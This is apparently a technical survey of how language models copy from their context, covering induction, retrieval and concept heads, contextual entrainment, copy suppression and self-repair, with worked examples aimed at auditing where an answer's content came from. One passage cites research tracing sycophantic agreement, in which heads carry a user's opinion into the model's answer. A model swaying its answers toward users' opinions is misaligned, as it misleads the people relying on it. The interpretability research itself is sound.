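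Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer. Induction heads formed in the same period. In small models, the researchers also ablated heads one at a time. They ran the model once to record all attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns held fixed. This separates the effect of what the head passes on from its effect on where later heads attend. They did not run ablations on the large models.

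| Models | Evidence that induction heads contribute | Evidence that they account for most of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| Large | medium, from correlations and analysis of the mechanism | medium, correlational |

These are the researchers' own ratings. Later work has narrowed the larger claim. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task shown in a few examples. In all three of its models, removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning a task from examples, while removing induction heads did more to reduce how much a longer context improved prediction. A copying detector relies only on the narrower claim that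 induction heads copy repeated sequences, which has much stronger evidence.

### Retrieval heads

Suppose a user asks "What is the invoice number?" and the model begins its answer with "7". The token before "7" in the answer differs from the one before "7" in the invoice, so the simplest induction head can't find a match and can help only from the second token onwards. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy the requested information from anywhere in a long text.

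They inserted a sentence, called the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. At each step of the answer, they counted a token as copied by a head if the position with the head's highest attention lay in the needle and held the token that the model was writing. The head's score is

retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copied ÷ number of tokens in the needle.

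A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called it a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads in the models they examined met this threshold. Versions of a model trained further for chat or longer texts had largely the same retrieval heads as the original.

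Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while masking random heads did much less harm. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads also made answers to questions about recent news articles worse. It made little difference when the model answered questions from what it had learned in training, without writing out its reasoning.

Unlike the induction scores, the retrieval score doesn't require the preceding tokens to match, and its test uses meaningful text instead of random tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of head by purpose: an induction head continues a local repetition, whereas a retrieval head fetches a distant span that is needed to answer the question. But the same head can qualify as both, because an induction head that is copying the needle also attends to the token about to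 be written. The retrieval score doesn't measure the head's output, so a head that attends to the right token but contributes nothing to its logit can still score 1.

The term "retrieval heads" does not always refer to the same heads. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving answers about long texts, uses "query-focused" retrieval heads, which need not copy text at all. Researchers select these heads by how much attention passes between a question and the relevant context in realistic tasks.

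### Retrieval heads change from token to token

An average over 600 tests can hide variation within one answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied Wu and colleagues' criterion at every step, counting a head as active if it was copying the current token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a step, but 238 were active at least once.

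The active heads overlapped only partly with a fixed list of the 20 heads that had the highest average scores. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets, which is the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.18 and 0.46 across five models. From one step to the next, the similarity of the active sets was only 0.28 to 0.51.

The similarity of 0.35 understates how well the list captures the active heads. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the similarity could not exceed 0.65 even if the list included every active head, and 0.35 means that it included roughly two-thirds of them. When Lin and colleagues lengthened the list to 100, the similarity fell to 0.12. The highest possible value for a list that long is 0.13, so it must have contained nearly all the active heads. Lin and colleagues took the drop as a sign that even a longer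 list misses the active heads, but it came from the many listed heads that were inactive at any one step.

A short fixed list of heads misses part of the copying, and a long one is useful only if the researcher checks which of its heads are active at every token. If the researcher counted the whole list as evidence of copying whenever a few of its heads attended to the context, copied text would be harder to tell from newly composed text.

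Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the particular heads active at a step. They ran the step once to find these heads, masked them and ran it again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed most of the needle tests, while masking the same number of heads from the fixed list caused far fewer failures. As they masked more of the active heads, other heads began to copy, including several from the fixed list, but accuracy still fell to zero by the time they had masked 20. The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model would write.

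In a more practical test, predicting the active heads at each step had only a small advantage over using a fixed set. Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of the context a model could see while answering questions that combine several facts. They compared heads predicted by a probe at each step with a fixed set of five. The changing set raised the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.50 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The other three models gained less than 0.02.

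### A copy score for each token

A copying detector needs an estimate of how much each head contributes to the written token, which direct logit attribution provides. Olsson and colleagues take the value vector at each earlier position, multiply it by the head's attention to that position, and pass the result through the head's output matrix and the model's final conversion to logits. They then subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

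Summing the contributions that come from earlier copies of the written token gives a copy score:

copy score(w) = Σ over heads Σ over positions *j* holding *w* of a(j) × u(j, w).

Here a(j) is the head's attention to position *j*, and u(j, w) is how much the head would raise the logit of *w* if it attended only to *j*. The sum is over the induction and retrieval heads found earlier.

Suppose three such heads are active when the model has written "Invoice 7Q-" and is about to write "44". The numbers are invented.

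| Head | Attention to "44" in the invoice | Logit increase at full attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 6.0 | 4.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The copy score is 4.80 + 2.00 + 0.18 = 6.98. Head C has the highest attention and would count as a retrieval head at this step, but it adds almost nothing to the score. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, an increase of 6.98 multiplies the odds of "44" by e^6.98, or about 1,075, relative to a token whose logit the three heads leave unchanged.

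The copy score for "720" is zero because that number appears nowhere in the context. The heads may well attend to "three" and "240", but attention to those positions does not count toward the score. This makes the score more useful here than removing the invoice, which made "720" look almost as dependent on the context as the invoice number.

The direct logit attribution score could also help when both the context and the model's weights can supply a token, such as "Italy" when the context states where Turin is. Unlike deletion, it uses the original run, so it can show that copying heads added, say, 3 to the logit of "Italy" while feed-forward layers added 4. It would not show whether the model would have written "Italy" without the copying heads.

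The method measures only a head's direct effect on the output. Olsson and colleagues noticed that the translation head often attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of its translation, and they suspected that later layers processed its output further. The method also misses the contribution of a previous-token head, although the induction head depends on it. The model rescales the hidden state before computing logits, so the contributions add up only if the researcher fixes the scale at its value in the original run. An ablation would change that scale.

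### Does an active head mean that the token was copied?

Most heads perform several operations. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read passages from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", such as the first token of the text, which heads attend to when they are idle. Oskin sorted the rest into twelve kinds of operation, including reading the previous token or an earlier occurrence of the current one. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of this remaining attention, and just one head came close to performing a single operation.

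Oskin then chose 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predicted that the model would next write whatever had followed the occurrence they attended to. This rule applied at only 10–20% of positions, but it improved the predictions more than any rule that ignored attention. Rules that chose the earlier occurrence by comparing text achieved a little over half of the improvement, so the heads carry information about the source of a copy that the text alone does not provide.

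An induction head can also be active when the model writes a word it isn't copying. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once a model has developed induction heads, it predicts "Potter" less well because it gives more probability to "Dursley". A detector that only checked whether the heads were active would mark "Potter" as copied, but the copy score would not, because the heads attend to "Dursley".

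In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a model can read the right word and still not reproduce it. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, short prompts containing one of 100 names and asked for the name. When they let only some consecutive layers read the name, layers in the first half did not help the model reproduce it. Two groups in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end, contributed most to copying it. Blocking either group's access to the name caused the most failures, while blocking the layers between them caused few.

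He and colleagues then stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that writes the answer attend to it as usual. Almost half of the answers now referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". Letting the other words attend to the name in just two layers restored much of the exact copying. Strong attention from late layers to a name therefore shows that the model is using the name, but whether it copied the wording still has to be checked against the text. The experiment covers one model and very short prompts, so the layer numbers in particular may not apply to other models or longer prompts.

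A high induction score is also an unreliable guide to how much a model depends on a head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained two versions of a model at each of three sizes, one on ordinary text alone and one on ordinary text mixed with copying exercises, using the same amount of computation for both. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz then ablated the highest-scoring induction head in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the change in accuracy on simple tasks taught by examples, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

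| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With exercises: induction heads | With exercises: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained with copying exercises lost less accuracy when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced spare heads that could stand in for one another. The result for the smallest model is noisy, since removing random heads improved its accuracy by 17%, which should not happen. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had stronger early induction heads and also depended on them more. The tasks also involve more than copying. Still, the two smaller sizes show that training can raise induction scores without making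 the model rely more on those heads, so a list of heads needs an ablation test in each model.

Finally, a model may copy from the wrong place. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, three of the leading models in mid-2026, to reproduce strings made of only two symbols and lists of measurements in Python format. All three models failed on many inputs, and they often reproduced far fewer than half of the longer ones exactly. Accuracy falls with length partly because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. A model that is right on 99.9% of tokens reproduces only 37% of 1,000-token strings perfectly.

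The models also failed more often on more repetitive strings, and length does not explain this because every string was 1,000 tokens long. Wen and colleagues made each string by repeating a short block and then changing some symbols at random, so fewer changes left the string more repetitive. A model that looks for a similar stretch of text and copies what came next would be expected to fail this way, because a repetitive string contains many similar stretches. They could not inspect the closed models' attention, but in a small transformer they trained themselves, the last attention layer attended to the correct position and also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby.

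Business documents often contain near-repetitions of this kind. If the context lists invoices 7Q-4418 and 7Q-4432, both continue "7Q-44", and a head that matches only the last few tokens may copy "32" when the correct ending is "18". Wu and colleagues saw similar errors in ordinary text, where retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. The copy score would correctly be high for the wrong invoice number, because the model did copy it. The positions the heads attended to would show which invoice it came from.

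## Telling word-for-word copying from copying by meaning

Suppose a user asks for the invoice summary in Italian, and the model writes "tre pompe" for "three pumps". The copy score for "pompe" is zero, as it was for "720", but some attention heads must have moved the meaning of "pumps" from the invoice to the answer. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found such heads and called them concept induction heads, because they copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its next token.

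### Two routes for copying a word

The paper's name comes from research on reading. Psychologists describe two routes for reading aloud. A reader can sound out a word letter by letter, or recognise it whole and retrieve its pronunciation. If a brain injury damages the letter-by-letter route, a person may still understand a printed word but say a different word, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

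In the dual-route model of induction, token induction heads correspond to sounding out a word, and concept induction heads correspond to recognising it whole. Token induction heads are the induction heads described in the previous section, which copy one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues propose that both kinds work in parallel when a model copies meaningful text.

Their test for separating the two relies on the fact that models split many words and names into several tokens. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token induction head that is about to copy the word carries only "w". A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" likelier one step later. The test uses activation patching:

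1. The clean prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens fill its first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. The researchers record one head's output in the clean prompt at the last random token, just before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.
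4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

The average over 1,024 names and other terms is the head's concept copying score:

concept copying score = average of [P(second token, head patched) − P(second token, nothing patched)].

The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and it measures the probability of the next token.

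A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by carrying a list of upcoming tokens, regardless of their meaning. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. In all four models they studied, the largest effect for random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for names. The scores are useful for ranking heads but are a poor measure of how much each one matters. Even the top head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average.

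The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token induction heads attend to "window" and its concept induction heads attend to "ane". The model has processed the whole word only once it reaches "ane", so the hidden state there can represent the word's meaning. Concept induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

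Few heads rank highly on both scores, but one of the top three token induction heads in Llama-2-7b also attends noticeably to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the heads do, the researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that was complete except for its last word. The second list held translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. In a nonsense version, both lists contained the same random tokens. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and ablated the highest-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with average outputs from ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the two sets of heads had nearly opposite effects:

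| Task | Example | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | random tokens, repeated | fails | unaffected |
| Translating | chiens → dogs | unaffected | accuracy falls sharply |
| Giving antonyms or synonyms | messy → neat | unaffected | accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | stumble → stumble | unaffected | unaffected |

The model still copied English words after either ablation because either route can copy them. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest when the researchers ablated 80 concept induction heads, about 8% of the model's 1,024 heads.

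Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, although ablating concept induction heads also damaged nonsense copying in OLMo. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token induction heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two routes may not have fully separated. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where copying the next token and copying the word are nearly the same task.

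A further experiment shows that concept induction heads supply a word's meaning, while other components determine the output language. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted the outputs into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, could instead change the language and keep the meaning. When the researchers patched these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English.

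### From exact copy to paraphrase

Longer passages show the same division. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a 29-word sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice and let it continue. The intact model reproduced the sentence exactly. After they ablated 32 token induction heads, the model paraphrased it, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and omitting "not without pleasure".

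The paraphrase still contains "a kind of opalescent light", five words in a row from the original. A word-for-word match therefore doesn't require the 32 ablated heads, though the remaining token induction heads may have helped to produce it. The paraphrase's coverage, the share of its words that lie in matching fragments, is 0.92, so by that measure it looks almost entirely copied. Its density is only 2.5, whereas an exact copy of the sentence would score 29.

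With 32 heads ablated, the models did not always preserve the meaning. OLMo-2-7b wrote that the narrator had reread the poet's lines, when the narrator had reread the comments on them. Pythia-6.9b changed the meaning more, adding that the comments were generally true. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, but the other three models wrote code that did something else. These are single examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because ablating that many changed the wording without stopping the copying altogether.

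### What a copying detector misses

An auditor who relies on token induction heads will miss paraphrases that come from the context. The ablation results show that a model can move content from the context without the heads that copy exact wording. If a chatbot restates a confidential document in new words, text matching finds little and the copy score stays low, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model composed the answer from what it learned in training.

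*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a user's opinion can sway the model's answer. It tested the ten heads that contributed most to this effect for induction behaviour. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed the tests for both prefix matching and copying, but none of the ten did, and the ten had copying scores close to zero. These ten heads carried the opinion even when it shared no tokens with the answer it pointed to.

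An auditor could adapt the translation experiment to test whether a paraphrase came from the context. In the invoice example, the auditor would record the concept induction heads' outputs on a version of the invoice that lists valves, then insert them as the model writes the Italian summary of the original. If the summary then says "valvole" (valves) instead of "pompe" (pumps), those heads carry the item from the invoice to the answer.

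Feucht and colleagues also describe a tool that takes less compute, the concept lens, which combines the weights of the top concept induction heads into one matrix. Applied to the hidden state for "cardinals", it brings out words related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The lens shows which meaning the heads could pick up at a position. This can help researchers choose which positions to examine, but it doesn't establish that the model used that meaning in its answer.

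### Training without a reward for copying

If exact copying and other uses of the context rely on different heads, a model should be able to learn one without much of the other. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this with a training method called Hapax, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss on every token. Hapax leaves a token out of the loss if it has followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. When "Invoice 7Q-4418" appears a second time, the loss includes "Invoice" but not the tokens in "7Q-4418". The model still receives those tokens as input, but its predictions of them don't affect training.

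The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, which left 31.7% of the tokens out of the loss. They gave both models sequences of 25 random tokens, each followed by a repeat of the sequence without its last token. At the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting the missing token.

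Losing nearly a third of the training signal might harm any skill, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 training steps, it completed 93.5% of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The Hapax model therefore copied less because of which tokens were left out, rather than how many.

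They also tested 34 tasks in which the model must produce the answer rather than extract it from the text. The prompt gives five examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new case. This report calls some of these answers recalled, such as "Cairo" for Egypt, and others composed, such as the plural of a noun. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, so the researchers ran a second version that excluded it from the examples.

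| | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Average accuracy, answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Tasks on which the model did significantly better | 9 | 13 |
| Average accuracy, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Tasks on which the model did significantly better | 2 | 26 |

The ordinary model's accuracy fell when the answer was missing from the examples, so some of its earlier success came from copying. But the Hapax model's large lead in the second version probably overstates its ability. Under the Hapax rule, a token counts towards the loss only if it has not followed the same preceding token earlier, so repeating an earlier continuation is always wrong where the loss is counted. The model can therefore learn to avoid such repeats, which is the right strategy in a test that never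 repeats an answer. Two other results fit this explanation. The Hapax model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on, and six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the score of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The near-equal averages in the first version are better evidence. They show that a model need not develop many strong induction heads before it can learn to produce answers that it cannot simply copy. Concept induction heads developed about as strongly in the Hapax model as in the ordinary one, and function-vector heads still contributed to the tasks. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

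Even so, the machinery may not be wholly separate. Previous-token heads, on which induction heads depend, can help with other jobs, such as joining the pieces of a word. The researchers took the output of an early layer containing such heads from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those layers were untrained, so some tendency towards induction may arise without any reward for copying. The tasks ask for short answers, and both models got most of them wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models compose whole paragraphs.

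Godey and Artzi's Copy-Paste models have an added head that takes over much of the copying, and the remaining induction was usually concentrated in one sharp head. Together with the Hapax results, this suggests that most token induction heads exist to exploit repetition and that a model can do much of its other work without them. Inactivity in these heads is therefore weak evidence about where an answer's content came from.

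### Words that become likelier just by being present

The context can also influence wording without either kind of copying. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that a token becomes more likely because it has appeared in the context, even if it is irrelevant to the question. This effect, called contextual entrainment, differs from induction in that it does not require the current token to have appeared earlier.

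The researchers put different contexts before questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" and measured the probability of a word from the context and of the correct answer. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of words from the context also rose in the other four models.

| Context | Example | Context word: without → with context | Correct answer: without → with context |
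|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Unrelated fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| One random word | Promotion | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The pull made the random word about ten times more likely to come next, but its probability was still only 0.35%. Copying a repeated sequence, by contrast, can make the next token almost certain.

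A researcher who looks only at the relative change can easily mistake entrainment for copying. In the removal test described earlier, a tenfold rise in probability gives a Δ of 2.3 and a hundredfold rise gives 4.6, and a token that truly depends on the source can have a Δ in the same range. The risk is greatest for words that were already plausible, because a modest increase in probability can make them the top prediction. Asked which continent Greece is on, Llama-3.1-8B favoured "Europe", but after the sentence "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia" it favoured "Asia". Here the question repeats the wording of the context, so induction heads may have added to the effect. When the context was the single word "Asia", "Europe" remained the top prediction.

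An auditor could use word order to tell copying from entrainment. After "Invoice 7Q-", copying should raise "44" far more than anything else in the invoice, while entrainment should also raise "Turin" and "pumps". The auditor could compare the rise for the token the model wrote with the rises for other words from the same source.

Niu and colleagues also searched for the heads responsible by attaching an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the search turned off 36 heads. With all heads on, the context raised the distracting word's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 on average. With those 36 off, the logit rose only from 7.87 to 8.01.

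In one example, the context falsely gave Moscow as the capital of Germany, and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions, but fell to 53rd and 68th when the heads were turned off. Turning them off lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3%.

These 36 heads are not a general list of entrainment heads. Other kinds of question required between 30 and 110 heads. Five repeated searches for heads using the capital-city questions produced sets that only partly overlapped (Jaccard similarities between 0.32 and 0.55). Several different sets of heads may be able to produce the effect or substitute for one another.

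*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* found a smaller set of shared heads that worked across 16 kinds of question. The researchers measured how much putting a sentence in the context raised its average log-probability per token as an answer. Across six models, the average rise was 2.02. Switching off the shared heads, which made up 2–4% of the total, reduced it to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Switching off a separate set for each kind of question reduced it to 0.05, but lowered accuracy more when there was no distracting context.

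This measure mixes entrainment with copying. The researchers supplied the earlier words of the sentence at each step, so after "Paris is part of" an induction head can find the same words in the context and promote "France". The shared heads may therefore include induction heads, and the figure of 2.02 overstates the effect of a word's mere presence in the context.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes on statements of opinion. In the Qwen3 family, the rise for a repeated statement fell from 3.91 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). Over the same range, the rise for a differently worded statement that supported a position on another question grew from 0.06 to 0.27. The researchers interpret this to mean that larger models pick up more of the topic and style of the context and rely less on its exact tokens. A text comparison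 cannot detect that influence because it leaves no matching words.

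## Allowing for heads that hold copying back

The heads described so far make words from the context more likely. Other heads lower the logits of words the model is about to repeat. Olsson and colleagues had already seen a few. These heads matter when building a copying detector because they can make copying heads look unimportant in an ablation test, and they also act on tokens that the model goes on to copy.

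### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain how such a head works. One of their examples is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, here "love".
2. A later head forms its query from that prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

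The numbers below are invented and treat these three words as the only options.

| Next word | Logit before | Change made by the head | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 5.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 60% | 17% |
| war | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 37% | 77% |
| peace | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3% | 6% |

The head does nothing to "war" directly. Its probability rises because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

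A copy-suppression head searches the context for the token that earlier layers predict and lowers that token's logit, whereas an induction head searches for the current token. McDougall and colleagues call heads "negative" if they mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they found that the negative heads in GPT-2 Small mostly perform copy suppression.

The term "anti-induction" has two meanings. McDougall and colleagues use it for heads that find a repeated sequence and lower the logit of its next token. Sabry and Belz use it for writing a sequence backwards, so that A B C is followed by C B A. Their models' scores for this stayed near zero even when the training data included exercises in it, but that result is not evidence about copy suppression.

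### The evidence from one head

McDougall and colleagues studied a single head, L10H7, in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The name means head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.

They first examined web text, sampling from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions just before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

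The head's weights provide evidence that does not depend on a choice of texts. The researchers ran two tests on every token in the vocabulary:

- **Output.** If the head attends only to one token, which logits does it lower? For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".
- **Attention.** If earlier layers predict only one token, which token in the context would attract the most attention? For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

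A head that only matches similar tokens could also pass the second test, so the researchers repeated the test with a query that represented the token as an input instead of as a prediction. The match was much weaker, so the head does respond to predictions.

Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head read from the 5% of context tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly. From each of those, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from their original values, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

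share explained = 1 − (divergence with only suppression kept ÷ divergence with the head ablated).

The result was 76.9%, which is high for a head's behaviour on ordinary text, but the figure depends on the measure. The share was 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each prediction. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, including heads that are not negative, so part of the 76.9% may be due to a lenient test.

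The account is weakest at explaining when the head acts. McDougall and colleagues tried to reproduce its attention using only the predicted tokens and the tokens in the context, which explained just 25% of its effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Something else in the hidden state also controls the head's attention, but they could not identify it, so they cannot predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

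The head also suppresses more than exact copies. For example, after a text about "prisons", it lowered the token "prison" most. It harmed individual predictions almost as often as it improved them, although it helped on average.

### Why ablation understates a copying head

When researchers ablate one component, later components may make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Copy suppression is one cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) explains the arithmetic. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. If a researcher ablates the first component, the second stops subtracting. The logit falls by only 0.3, so the test measures less than a third of what the first component contributed.

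The standard example is a naming task. If a text begins "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Performance is measured by the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In GPT-2 Small, three heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Yet Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28 from 2.57. A researcher relying on that figure would conclude that the three heads hardly matter.

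McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to two negative heads. These heads normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, and after the ablation they do both less. Another part of the self-repair comes from backup heads, which start to attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these effects on the same task in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. They silenced copying heads until they had removed about 0.8 from the heads' direct contribution to the margin, then measured how much each kind of response restored:

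fall in the margin = contribution removed − weaker suppression − response of other components − rescaling.

Rescaling is the adjustment the model makes to the hidden state before computing logits. The table shows rounded figures for four of the six sizes.

| Model | Contribution removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other components | Restored by rescaling | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
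| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative fall means the margin grew. In the two smaller models, silencing the copying heads made the answer slightly better, which would normally suggest that those heads were useless or harmful. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the test while holding the two suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs. In Pythia-410M, the margin now fell by 0.73, close to the 0.80 the researchers had removed.

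Self-repair was weaker in the larger models, so the ordinary ablation was less misleading there. But self-repair was still substantial, and its causes varied. Reduced suppression accounted for most of the repair in Pythia-410M and none of it in Pythia-1B. Gupta and colleagues counted exactly two suppression heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, some of its effect would be counted under "other components", and part of the apparent decline in suppression's contribution to repair would come from the counting method.

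Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating in two stages. They measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model, then remove the three main copying heads and measure every head again. Ablating a backup head has little effect in the intact model but a much larger effect after the main heads are removed. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The researcher needs to know the main copying heads beforehand, and can find them using the induction and retrieval scores.

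Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components behind "self-repair" are already at work before any ablation, rather than reacting to damage. They studied four models with 7–9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, they weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, in steps, instead of deleting those neurons. Most components changed linearly as the signal weakened, whereas a component that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In GPT-2 Small's naming task, seven of the ten heads they could test changed linearly, and all seven opposed the copying heads.

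The true-or-false task does not involve copying, so only the GPT-2 result is direct evidence about copy suppression. If that result holds more widely, an auditor can measure suppression in an ordinary run without ablating anything first.

### Copying develops before suppression

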